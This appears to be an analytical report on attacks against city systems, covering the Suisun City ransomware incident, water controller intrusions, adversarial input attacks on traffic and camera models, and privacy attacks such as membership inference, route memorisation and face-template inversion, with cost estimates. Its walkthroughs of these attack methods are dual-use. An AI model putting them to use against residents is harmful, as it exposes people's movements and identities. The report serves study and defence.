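At about 5:45 a.m. on 7 August 2026, malicious software infected the computers of Suisun City, a California city of about 30,000 people. Suisun City's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026) reports that the software affected the routing of 911 calls, police and fire dispatch, records and other services. The city shut down its entire network to contain the software and preserve evidence, and declared a state of emergency the next day.

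Emergency calls still got through because Suisun City's dispatchers moved to the Solano County dispatch centre. In KTVU's *Suisun City cyberattack forces closure of City Hall, 911 re-routing*, a local chief said police officers and firefighters were responding to calls normally. No published figures compare response times before and after the attack, so the move may have caused short delays.

Less urgent services were disrupted for weeks. City Hall closed, and its water counter reopened on 18 August but took only cash and cheques. The city twice postponed water shutoffs for customers who were behind on their bills. In-person access to all City Hall departments returned in the week of 22 September. By then, 46 days after the attack, the dispatchers were still working through the county centre.

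The permit portal and the system for requesting public records stayed online because both ran outside the city's network, where neither the malicious software nor the shutdown reached them. But with this arrangement, an attack on an outside supplier could interrupt the same service in many cities at once.

The attack was a system intrusion, and none of the published accounts mentions AI. Local News Matters' *Our records are hostage* (2026) reports that the city council called an emergency meeting to consider demands from a "person or persons" behind the malware. This suggests ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident* (Coker, 2026) notes that officials had not confirmed it. On 21 August, the city said it had found no sign that the attack had affected personal data, but was still checking.

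Suisun City's account is good evidence of what stopped working, because residents could see that City Hall was closed. It is weaker evidence of the cause, which investigators had not made public. Coker reports incidents at two other local governments: Coweta, Oklahoma, disclosed a ransomware attack on 5 August, and Washburn County, Wisconsin, shut down its technology services in response to a cyber incident that it confirmed the next day.

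### Water controllers in at least 12 states

A week and a half before the attack on Suisun City, intruders began locking American water utilities out of their programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that read sensors and operate pumps and valves. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning issued with the Environmental Protection Agency, says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July.

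The intruders reached internet-connected controllers and changed their network addresses and passwords. In some cases they had to turn on password protection before they could set a password, which suggests that the utility had been running the controller without one. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes could not control it. The consequences depended on what each controller did. If a controller is used only for monitoring, the utility can send someone to read the gauges, but losing a pump controller may reduce water pressure unless staff can run the pump by hand.

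Utilities reported loss of pressure and flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, and that state officials said drinking water quality was not compromised. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later assessed that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

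These statements can all be true. A utility usually issues a boil-water notice as a precaution when pressure falls, before any test shows the water is unsafe. A notice in one town is a small event for a national agency, but not for a resident with a newborn or a restaurant that has to close.

CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted in July. The number of utilities that lost control of their equipment may be lower, because one utility may have several exposed systems and some attempts may have failed. By 4 August, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) was reporting possible intrusions in at least a dozen states, again without widespread disruption.

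CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspect Iran-backed hackers were involved. This is plausible because EPA (2026) and other agencies had warned in April about Iranian-affiliated attacks on the same kind of equipment. But the FBI did not name a culprit in its July warning, and other attackers could also have read the April warning.

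The utilities had almost four months between the two warnings to disconnect their controllers, but some may not have known that the controllers were exposed. CISA said that operators, suppliers and contractors sometimes install mobile-network modems without documenting them, and that a utility's routine security scans can miss these modems. The FBI added that contractors had given several victims similar network setups, so one attack method could work on many of the contractors' customers.

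None of the published accounts describes an attack on an AI model. The attacks also bore little resemblance to those in research on false water readings, in which the attacker stays below a detector's alarm threshold. Staff quickly notice when they can't log in to a pump controller. One organisation, however, reported unexpected differences in the control programs at several sites. An altered program could go unnoticed much longer than a changed password, and restoring a backup would not help if the backup was made after the change.

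### The cases by class

| Case | Class of attack | AI's part | Reported harm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran's traffic cameras, up to February 2026 | System intrusion, probably AI-assisted | Probably analysed footage | Helped plan the killing of Khamenei; tracked residents | Anonymous officials, Iranian politicians, earlier leaks |
| Cameras in southern Israel, 2023 | System intrusion | None reported | Helped Hamas watch army patrols | Israeli media |
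| Two cameras in Kyiv, reported in January 2024 | System intrusion | None reported | Exposed air defences | Ukraine's security service |
| Dahua cameras, June–July 2026 | System intrusion | None reported | Gave a stranger access to up to 14,530 devices | The operator's own files |
| Crosswalks in Silicon Valley and Seattle, April 2025 | System intrusion, AI-assisted | Cloned voices | Disrupted guidance for blind pedestrians | Recordings; public records in California |
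| Crosswalks in Denver, March 2026 | System intrusion | None reported | Added political insults to guidance | Recordings, city officials |
| Suisun City, August 2026 | System intrusion | None reported | Moved 911 dispatch; closed City Hall for weeks | The city's own updates |
| Water controllers, July 2026 | System intrusion | None reported | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Federal agencies |

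An attacker may still have used AI as a tool in cases marked "None reported". If an attacker had a language model write a password-guessing program, nothing in a water pump's controller would show it. AI use is much more likely to be recorded when it produces speech or pictures, such as a cloned voice, because the public hears or sees the output.

No case in the table is an input attack. Searching the OECD's AI incident database for one requires care, because it lists harmful uses of AI as well as attacks on AI, and a count of its entries about cities would mix the two. For example, it includes the Tehran operation because the attackers probably used AI to analyse footage, although nobody attacked an AI model. The database also draws on news articles, so it would omit an input attack that no journalist heard about.

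### Are input attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

Some input attacks on public services have come to light, including the alleged use of wigs to fool a face-recognition check, which left evidence in the form of false benefit claims and missing money. A person who wore a patterned shirt to fool a street camera, or a driver who reported a false position in a traffic queue to get a green light sooner, would leave no such evidence.

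An empty record can be consistent with very different numbers of attacks. If each attack independently has a probability *r* of entering the record, the chance that *n* attacks all stay out of it is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

If half of all attacks are recorded, at least one out of five would almost certainly be on record. If only 1% are recorded, nearly 300 attacks could occur with a 5% chance that none would be on record. Nobody has measured the recorded share, *r*, for input attacks on city systems, and it surely differs between an attack that uses a patterned shirt and one that causes a jam on a main road.

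System intrusions also go unnoticed. The Dahua campaign came to light because its operator made a mistake, and most of what is known about Tehran comes from people who spoke after the operation succeeded. The victims' monitoring did not expose either operation. The record is therefore biased towards attackers who want attention, demand money, break something obvious or talk afterwards. Input attacks could be missing from the record partly because they suit people who want none of those things.

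There are also good reasons to think that input attacks are rare. An attacker who wants to disrupt a junction, a pump or a crosswalk can often find equipment with a factory password or no password and control it directly. A printed pattern takes more work and can change only one model's output. Some published sign attacks failed in most tests on commercial cars, which suggests that many attempts would not work. Some targets are also still scarce, since few junctions depend on reports from connected cars.

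Attacks with large effects are more likely to be rare than unrecorded. If false reports had repeatedly blocked a city's main roads, engineers would have looked for a cause and some would probably have found it. The absence of records is only weak evidence that small attacks benefiting one person are rare. A shop owner who gained a few seconds of green light, or a protester whom a detector missed, would have no reason to tell anyone, and the city would have no reason to investigate.

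Cities could reduce the uncertainty by having staff check their models' output. For example, a hidden banner might make a traffic camera undercount cars in 2% of all minutes. Staff who compared the model's counts with the video for 150 randomly chosen minutes would then have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected minute. They would still have to work out whether the cause was an attack, rain or a dirty lens. This check would almost never catch a patterned shirt that passed the camera once, because 150 minutes is only about 0.35% of a month. The city would also have to store the video until staff checked it, which would give an intruder more footage to copy.

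## Measurements of what attackers can learn about residents

An attacker can learn about residents by breaking into a city's systems and copying stored footage, or by inferring facts from data or models that the city publishes or shares. For example, if a transport agency releases travel records without names, someone who saw a neighbour at two stations could match one card to that neighbour. A strong password protects stored footage, but it can't prevent this kind of inference because anyone can download the records.

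Attackers can steal data and draw inferences from it, as Israel reportedly did when it worked out guards' routines from Tehran's traffic cameras. Researchers have measured how much such inference can reveal, mostly in studies that used real data but involved no real attacker.

### How many sightings single out one person

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) examined 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people. The records located each person only to the hour and the nearest phone antenna. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the places and times less precise lowered this share only slowly.

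A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose one person in 100 is near a given antenna at a given hour. Of 1.5 million people, 15,000 would match the first point, 150 would match the first two, and one or two would match the first three. On average, only 0.015 people would match all four by chance. Real traces overlap more, because neighbours and colleagues share many of their points.

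To link a trace to a named person, an attacker has to learn some of its points elsewhere, for example from a social media post or by seeing the person, and can then read the rest of the trace. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes such a case in New York, where anyone with paparazzi photographs could track celebrities through published trip data because the taxi numbers were poorly disguised.

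Khaled El Emam and other critics argued that high uniqueness figures came from small datasets. They estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the method behind that estimate. It assumes that everybody is either unique or has exactly one double. In a sample of one person in five, a double is missing 80% of the time, so if *u* is the share who are unique in the full dataset, the share who look unique in the sample is

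$$0.8+0.2u.$$

In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86%, which gives an estimate (*u*) of 30% for the full population of one million. The true figure for the full population was about 70% with two points and 98% with four.

Farzanehfar and colleagues' estimate for a whole country is less certain. Their model predicts that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people, but the lower bound they derived mathematically is 22%. Uniqueness should fall as a dataset grows, yet the model predicts 99% for 20 million people, slightly more than they measured among one million, so its predictions are probably a little high. When they varied its assumptions, the result for 20 million ranged from 43% to 100%. Phone habits also affect how many people can be singled out. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled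 out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, where many made few calls.

Hiding the city and dates in location data gives residents little protection. The publisher of a dataset on 100,000 people in Japan had replaced coordinates with squares on a grid whose location was undisclosed, and dates with day numbers. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, flipped and rotated the grid and compared its crowded areas with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then looked for days when people did not commute. Five of these fell outside weekends, including one Tuesday, and the pattern fitted only one stretch of the Japanese holiday calendar, starting on 15 September 2019. With the dates matched this way, the quietest day in residential areas was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck.

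With places and times restored, two points at half-hour precision singled out about 97% of the people in the data. About 68% had a combination of home and workplace that was unique in the dataset, and adding a third frequently visited place raised this to 91%. Mishra and colleagues did not try to name anyone. Most residents of the region are not in the dataset, so an attacker looking for a neighbour might find a trace that fits but belongs to somebody else. It would help the attacker to know whether the neighbour is in the data.

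### Membership inference from location counts

Cities often publish totals, such as hourly passenger counts at each station, instead of individual traces. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, measured how well an attacker could tell whether a particular person was among those counted.

In one version, the attacker already has movement records for some people, including the target. The attacker draws many random groups from these people, for example 100 per group, with the target in half of the groups, and adds up each group's movements. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish totals that include the target from those that don't, and runs it on the published totals.

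Suppose the target is a nurse who leaves home before dawn and returns late. The averages might look like this:

| Station and hour | Groups without the nurse | Groups with the nurse | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home station, 5 a.m. | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Hospital station, 6 a.m. | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Home station, 11 p.m. | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2 |

The squared differences between the published totals and the averages without the nurse add up to 3.08 (0.64 + 1 + 1.44). For the averages with the nurse, they add up to 0.08, so the nurse is probably in the data. Real attacks use a week of hourly data from hundreds of stations. Pyrgelis and colleagues gave the classifier summary statistics for each station instead of the hourly values.

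Individuals are harder to detect in larger groups. Among 1,000 passengers, the hospital station's 6 a.m. total would average 30 and typically vary by five or six, so one extra nurse would hardly show.

The team tested the attack on London travel cards and San Francisco taxis. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier rates a random group with the target above a random group without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. In London, the average was 0.94 for groups of 50, 0.83 for groups of 100, and close to 0.5 for groups of 1,000. But an attacker who had seen earlier totals for the same groups, and knew whether the target belonged to them, scored 0.99 even with 9,500 passengers. An attacker could get such totals if a city published statistics on the same neighbourhood every week. The same attack scored only 0.57 on groups of 500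 taxis, whose movements are much less regular than a commuter's.

These experiments used the 10,000 busiest of four million cards, and occasional passengers would probably be harder to find. Critics also doubted that an attacker would have real movement records for so many people. In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement by generating artificial people whose movements fitted the published totals. The attacker needed to know only some of the target's visits. On unprotected totals for 1,000 people, their attack scored 0.99, as high as the older method on the same data.

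### Models that memorise routes

A city might share a model that predicts where people go next while keeping the underlying records private. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) tested whether such models retain individual routes. They compared the probability a model assigned to each route in its training data with the probabilities it assigned to similar routes by other people. Without memorisation, about 10% of the training routes should rank in the top tenth. For one simple neural network, the share was 22% with data from Shanghai, 67% with data from Shenzhen and 89% with data from Japan.

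An attacker who knows where somebody works could give the model that location and see where the predicted route leads, perhaps to a home or a clinic. Routes that a model had memorised more strongly took fewer attempts to recover. Each model was trained on only 2,000 routes, and a model trained on a whole city's routes might memorise less of each person's movements.

People with regular routines were generally the most exposed. Their data is also the most useful for planning a bus service, so a city can't simply leave it out.

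### Rebuilding a face from a template

A face recognition system stores a list of numbers, called a template, for each person, usually instead of a photograph. A template often has 512 numbers, and the system reports a match when the list it computes from a new face is similar enough to the template to exceed a threshold.

Someone who steals face templates, the lists of numbers a recognition model computes from faces, may be able to identify people without reconstructing their faces. If they can run the same model on photographs from social media, they can compare the results with the stolen templates. Without a suitable photograph, they can try template inversion, which reconstructs a face from its template.

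In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) trained a small network to convert one face recognition model's templates into the format that a freely available face generator uses. The attacker must be able to run the target model but does not need its internal parameters. The team then checked how often four other recognition systems accepted the rebuilt faces as the original person.

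| Template the attacker has | Average acceptance | Range across the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary model | 83.7% | 65.7–99.2% |
| From the same model, using low-resolution photographs | 63.3% | 45.4–88.0% |
| From a "privacy-preserving" model (HFCF) | 83.1% | 66.5–98.3% |
| From HFCF, scrambled with MLP-Hash | 66.2% | 54.7–82.1% |
| From HFCF, scrambled with SlerpFace | 28.0% | 7.8–79.4% |
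| From HFCF, scrambled with PolyProtect | 19.6% | 5.6–50.3% |

HFCF offered no real protection here because it conceals the photograph but leaves the template usable. MLP-Hash normally scrambles each person's template differently, but Han and colleagues used one setting for everybody, so their result may understate its protection. The low-resolution result is the most relevant to cities because street cameras often capture small, blurred faces.

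The systems' thresholds accept 1% of non-matching faces. That is loose for a city, because a search of 100,000 people would return about 1,000 false matches.

If an attacker does not know which model produced a stolen face template, older inversion methods rebuild faces that are accepted only about 1% of the time, no more often than random faces. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combined networks trained on five types of template and raised the acceptance rate to between 35% and 47% for six models outside the training set. The rate was only 19% to 21% when the rebuilt face was compared with a different photograph of the same person. This lower rate is a better guide to whether an attacker could recognise that person elsewhere.

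People can replace a leaked password but not their face. Even if a city switched to a new recognition model, which would make the old templates useless for direct comparison, a picture rebuilt from an old template would still resemble the same person. Most of Han and colleagues' rebuilt faces fooled systems other than the one that had made the template. If a city scrambles its templates with a secret that it can change, it can replace a leaked template, provided that the secret doesn't leak with it.

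### What smart meters reveal

A smart meter measures a household's total electricity use, but each appliance leaves its own pattern in the total. A kettle that draws 3 kW for three minutes uses 0.15 kWh. In one-minute readings, it appears as a jump of 3 kW. In a half-hourly reading, it raises average power by 0.3 kW, which many other appliances could do. In a daily total of 8 kWh, it is less than 2%.

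*Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026) covers models that separate a home's total electricity use into the amounts used by the fridge, microwave, lights and sockets. The microwave and lights reveal more about residents than the fridge does, because a fridge runs whether or not anyone is home.

Even half-hourly electricity readings can show whether somebody is home. If a household usually uses 0.5 kWh per half-hour in the evening but stays at 0.05 kWh for a week, the residents are probably away. Regular use at 3 a.m. might mean a night shift or a new baby. Lights on timers and cars that charge overnight can mislead an observer, but a burglar could watch the readings for longer before acting. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) cites research on preventing this kind of detection.

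A utility could collect only daily totals, but then it could not charge different prices at different times of day, and the theft detectors tested on half-hourly readings would not work. A home battery can smooth out the pattern of electricity use, but the household has to pay for it.

Language models make it easier to interpret such records. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports that 8.5% of a model's inferences concerned medical conditions, and some concerned the user's family. Some inferences were wrong. Phones hold far more personal information than a meter, so the result shows only what might be possible if an attacker combined several city datasets.

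### Searching footage by description

People recorded on stolen video used to have a little protection because footage was tedious to watch. The company 3dEYE now advertises a search that finds moments in footage from a typed description or an example, and can turn any search into a permanent alert. Constantin (2026), in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, summarises a WIRED investigation of a tool that police can use without a number plate, name or suspected crime. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports experts' concern about software that pools data from many police sources.

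The search is intended for police, and none of these accounts describes an attack. But an intruder with a stolen login could run the same search without copying the video or building a model. The exposed licence plate readers gave strangers a list of cars, and a search tool could also help them find a pedestrian.

The searches make mistakes. Models that analysed police body-camera footage missed basic details, such as whether an officer had drawn a gun, in one case out of four, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). Footage from fixed street cameras may be easier to analyse, but even a small error rate matters in a crowd. If 50 of 100,000 passers-by have red backpacks, a search that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else returns 45 correct results and about 1,000 wrong ones. A stalker could still look through these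 results in an afternoon, but police who relied on them without checking could wrongly suspect about 1,000 people.

Some search systems store numerical summaries of images, and these can also reveal identity. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) measures this leakage in general-purpose image models and proposes a filter that removes some of it.

### Keeping less data and processing it on the device

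Deleting data early limits how much an intruder can take in one theft. If a city keeps footage for 30 days, an intruder who copies everything once gets 30 days of it, compared with one day if the city deletes footage daily. An intruder who stays unnoticed for 60 days gets 90 days of footage with 30-day retention and 61 with daily deletion, so early deletion helps much less against long intrusions.

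Publishing totals for shorter periods also weakens membership inference, but not by much for commuters. When Pyrgelis and colleagues' attacker had seen earlier totals for the same groups of 1,000 passengers, the score fell from about 0.99 for a week of totals to 0.97 for a Monday, 0.91 for eight hours on a Monday, and 0.80 for a Saturday.

When cities keep data only briefly, police lose evidence of crimes that people report late, planners cannot compare this year's traffic with last year's, and engineers lose the video they need to check whether a model has been miscounting.

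A city can avoid storing footage centrally by running the model on each camera and sending only the result. If a junction camera sends "eleven cars", an intruder on the city's server learns nothing about who was driving. Somebody who breaks into the camera itself can still watch live. The city also pays for more capable cameras and can't recheck a count later.

Processing data on the device protects privacy much less if the output identifies people. If a camera discards the picture but sends the number plate with a time and place, an attacker can still use that data to follow the car. An attacker can also identify people from face templates by matching them or rebuilding the faces. *LBFTI* (2026), another study of template inversion, lists interception during transmission, database leaks and insiders among the ways to obtain templates. Encrypting transmissions makes interception harder but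 doesn't protect templates from an intruder who reaches the database.

### Differential privacy

A city can add random noise to totals before publishing them. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. A publishing method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

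Under ε-differential privacy, including a record can't make any result more than *e*^ε times as likely. If an attacker starts with even odds that the record is in the data, the results can't raise that probability above *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε). A smaller ε therefore gives more privacy.

The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the totals. Δ depends on what counts as a record. It is 1 if a record is a single visit, but in Pyrgelis and colleagues' London data it was 207 when a record was everything a person did in a week.

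| ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty about the record | Average noise per total, protecting one visit | Average noise per total, protecting one person's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 | 2,070 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1 | 207 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.1 | 21 |

Noise of 10 changes an hourly total of 400 passengers at a station by 2.5%, which hardly matters to a planner, but it makes a total of four at a rural stop useless. Noise of 207 would make most hourly totals useless.

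Protecting single visits reduces accuracy very little, but the protection weakens as visits add up. For ten visits at ε = 1, the limit on the ratio rises from *e* to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Guan and colleagues' attack still scored above 0.9 against noise that protects single visits, and 0.84 on phone records when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits. They conclude that protection is effective only if it covers a person's whole record, or at least a whole day of it.

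Better methods add less noise by using regular patterns over time. Pyrgelis and colleagues tested one on London groups of 9,500 people, against an attacker who had perfect knowledge of the groups. At ε = 1, the method removed about 90% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, but the published totals were off by 70% on average. At ε = 10, the error fell to 3%, but an attacker who had trained on similarly noisy totals lost only about 20% of the advantage.

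Noise in published totals does not protect the original records on the city's server. Phones could add noise to their locations before sending them, so that the city never holds the true locations. When Mishra and colleagues simulated this with a privacy radius of 1 km, Nagoya was still recognisable, and repeated visits to the same place continued to leak information. If a phone's reported position is typically 1 km off in a random direction each night, averaging the positions from 100 nights gives a point about 100 metres from the owner's home.

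## Estimates of economic and environmental damage

Privacy harms, such as a stranger learning where someone sleeps, are hard to price. The best evidence of what attacks cost cities is the invoices for rebuilding their computer systems. These invoices follow system intrusions, mostly with ransomware, and none covers a loss caused by feeding an AI model deceptive input. For these input attacks, the available figures are calculated by multiplying simulated or assumed effects by a price.

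### What cities have paid

In March 2018, attackers locked Atlanta's computers and demanded $51,000, which the city refused to pay. *Atlanta's ransomware attack may cost the city $17M* (Becker's Hospital Review) divides the estimated $17 million into about $6 million of existing contracts and $11 million of possible further costs. Most of the $6 million went on security services and software upgrades, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The total therefore includes spending on better security, which isn't strictly a loss.

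Other losses have no dollar estimate. The City Attorney's office lost 71 of its 77 computers and ten years of documents, according to Engadget's *Atlanta ransomware attack may cost another $9.5 million to fix* (2018). The police lost years of patrol car video, and their chief said the loss could weaken some drunk-driving cases.

A year later, attackers asked Baltimore for about $76,000, and the mayor also refused to pay (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020). ITPro's *Recovery costs for Baltimore hack to exceed $18m* puts the total at $18.2 million, of which $10 million was for the clean-up and about $8 million was "deferred or lost revenue". When a resident pays a $100 water bill two months late, the city loses only the interest, about 80 cents at 5% a year, whereas it loses the full amount of a parking fine that is never issued. Water billing was still offline in the eighth week, according to Associated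 Press' *Baltimore approves $10M in funding for cyber attack relief* (2019), so much of the $8 million may have arrived late. If three-quarters of it did, the attack cost the city about $12 million.

The most expensive recent case was in Hamilton, Ontario, where attackers disabled nearly 80% of the city's network in February 2024. They demanded about C$18.5 million, which the city refused to pay. CP24 (2025) reported that the city had spent C$18.3 million on recovery by July 2025, including more than C$14 million on outside experts. Hamilton never recovered several systems, including the one that managed its traffic signals.

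St. Paul, Minnesota, refused to pay a ransom after an attack in July 2025. Its unplanned recovery costs were $2.5 million, including more than $2 million for services, according to Hoodline (2026). An attack on Middletown, Ohio, in August 2025 stopped water billing for five months. Breached.company's *Five months of financial chaos, $1M+ in recovery costs* itemises about $1.03 million of initial spending but leaves out overtime, lost revenue and legal costs.

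Work (2026) reports in *Winona County paid $128K ransom after cyberattack; then was attacked again* that Winona County, Minnesota, paid $128,539 to restore services and protect personal information after an attack in January 2026. Different criminals attacked the county in April.

| Case | Ransom | Recovery cost | Other recorded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 2018 | $51,000, refused | Up to $17 million | Legal documents, police video |
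| Baltimore, 2019 | About $76,000, refused | $10 million | About $8 million in late or lost revenue |
| Hamilton, 2024 | About C$18.5 million, refused | C$18.3 million | Several systems unrecoverable |
| St. Paul, 2025 | Refused | $2.5 million | Personal data of 12,484 people |
| Middletown, 2025 | Not published | $1.03 million | Five months without water billing |
| Winona County, January 2026 | $128,539, paid | Not published | Some services reverted to paper |

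Recovery cost Atlanta more than 300 times the ransom demand, but cost Hamilton about the same as the demand, so the ratio of recovery cost to ransom often given in news stories mostly reflects how much the attackers demanded. The ratio is also a poor argument for paying, because a city that buys a decryption key still has to find out how the attackers got in and check or rebuild its machines.

### Losses that cities don't count

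An attack on Nevada's state government in August 2025 affected more than 60 agencies and disrupted systems for 28 days. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report* lists only $1.3 million for contractors and $211,000 for overtime. A security executive told the newspaper he doubted that these figures included the economic cost of the outage.

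Residents paid some of that cost. Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026) describes closed motor vehicle offices, stalled background checks for gun buyers, and delays for people newly applying for food aid and health insurance. Someone who waited three weeks for food aid may have borrowed money at a high rate, and government reports don't count that interest.

Data theft also creates costs for residents. FOX 9's *St. Paul data breach* reports that the attackers took names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn’t pay ransom for cyberattack* reports that the mayor offered city employees a year of free credit monitoring. If each of the 12,484 people affected spent two hours checking accounts and freezing their credit, and their time was worth $21 an hour, they would lose about $524,000 in total, not counting any fraud. That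 total is equal to a fifth of what the city spent.

Cities can also take on residents' losses. When ransomware disrupted utility payments in Vicksburg, Mississippi, this autumn, the mayor promised no late penalties or shut-offs (Greig, 2026, *Mississippi mayor says ransomware incident led city to shut down systems*). This protected customers, but the city had to wait for its money.

Comparitech's *On average, government offices suffer a month of downtime after ransomware attacks* puts the average outage at 27.8 days and the average cost at nearly $83,600 a day. Multiplying the two gives $2.3 million, close to St. Paul's bill. But this product equals the average cost of an attack only if the daily cost is unrelated to the length of the outage. If small offices with few staff tend to stay offline longest, the product is too high.

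Published losses probably over-represent large ones, since a city that loses $20,000 has little reason to publicize it. Some cities hit by ransomware haven't disclosed their costs. *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* (Topping, 2026) reports that Lancaster had recovered about 90% of its data and programs three weeks after an attack in August, but the city has published no cost. Suisun City's manager has confirmed that attackers encrypted the city's files and demanded money but won't say how much, according to *Bay Area Cities Hit by Ransomware as Hackers Target Public Agencies* (Focal News, 2026).

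### The price of a traffic jam

Suppose an attack on traffic signals or route guidance delays 20,000 vehicles by 15 minutes each. That is 5,000 vehicle-hours. With 1.5 people in each vehicle and an hour of a person's time worth $20, the lost time costs

$$5{,}000\times1.5\times\$20=\$150{,}000.$$

If an idling engine burns 0.4 gallons an hour, the jam also wastes 2,000 gallons of petrol and emits about 17.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average American car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, so the jam emits about as much as four cars do in a year.

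Using official values changes the estimated cost very little and the estimated emissions somewhat more. The US Department of Transportation's November 2024 guidance values an hour of travel at $21.10 per person, in 2023 prices. The 2022 national travel survey found about 1.5 people per vehicle, so the occupancy assumption needs no change. The US Department of Energy puts fuel use while idling at 0.16 gallons an hour for a compact car and 0.39 for a large one, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts emissions at 8.887 kg of carbon dioxide per gallon.

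| | With assumed values | With official values |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lost time | $150,000 | $158,000 |
| Fuel wasted | 2,000 gallons | 800–1,950 gallons |
| Carbon dioxide | 17.8 tonnes | 7.1–17.3 tonnes |

Inflation since 2023 would raise the figure in the first row by perhaps 10%. Electric cars and petrol cars that switch off their engines when stopped would lower the figures in the other two rows.

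This leaves out several costs. The fuel is worth up to about $6,000 at $3 a gallon. Trucks also cost more to delay than cars, and the American Transportation Research Institute estimates the cost at about $91 an hour per truck in 2023. If 1,000 of the 20,000 vehicles were trucks, using that figure for them would add roughly $15,000.

The harm from delayed ambulances is harder to price than either of these losses and could be larger. In *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons*, Anupam Jena and colleagues studied older Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest. Ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer on marathon mornings, and 28.2% of patients admitted on marathon days died within 30 days, compared with 24.9% on ordinary days. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million per death prevented, that 3.3-percentage-point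 rise in the risk of death costs about $436,000 per patient, nearly three times the value of the time lost by all 20,000 vehicles.

Few such patients would be on the road, however. If a city has ten a day, and a one-hour jam covers a tenth of their routes, the expected number affected is about 0.04, which adds $18,000 and brings the total to around $200,000. That average of 0.04 conceals almost all the uncertainty about the ambulances, because most such attacks would delay no heart patient and a few might contribute to a death.

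The assumed 15-minute delay is the weakest part of the estimate. In a simulation of Cologne, feeding the controller 20 false cars per lane raised the average wait by about 23 seconds. For 20,000 vehicles, that adds up to 128 vehicle-hours, or about $4,000. Even this may be too high, because it values each second at the same rate as in a long delay, and a driver who gets home 23 seconds late probably won't notice the loss. An attack would reach the larger figure only if it blocked a road or misdirected traffic across a whole district for about an hour.

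### How one sector's loss spreads

A traffic jam also costs people who weren't in it money, such as a shop owner whose deliveries don't arrive. Economists estimate these indirect losses with the inoperability input-output model, which Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang introduced in 2001. *Inoperability* is the share of a sector's normal output that it fails to produce, from 0 to 1.

Take road freight as sector 1 and warehousing as sector 2. An attack directly costs freight 10% of its business. Freight firms account for 30% of the warehouses' business, and warehouses account for 20% of the freight firms'. The inoperabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ then satisfy

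$$q_1=0.2\,q_2+0.10,\qquad q_2=0.3\,q_1.$$

In the first round, freight loses 10%, so the warehouses lose 3%. They order less transport, which costs freight another 0.6%, and so on, with each round much smaller than the last. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the end point directly:

$$q_1=\frac{0.10}{1-0.2\times0.3}\approx0.106,\qquad q_2\approx0.032.$$

Knock-on effects raise freight's loss of output from 10% to 10.6% and cut output by 3.2% at the warehouses, which were not attacked. If freight normally produces $100 million a week and warehousing $50 million, they lose $10.6 million and $1.6 million a week. The total of $12.2 million is 22% more than the direct loss of $10 million.

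With many sectors, the model collects the coefficients in a matrix *A*\* and the direct losses in a vector *c*\*, and the solution is

$$q=(I-A^*)^{-1}c^*.$$

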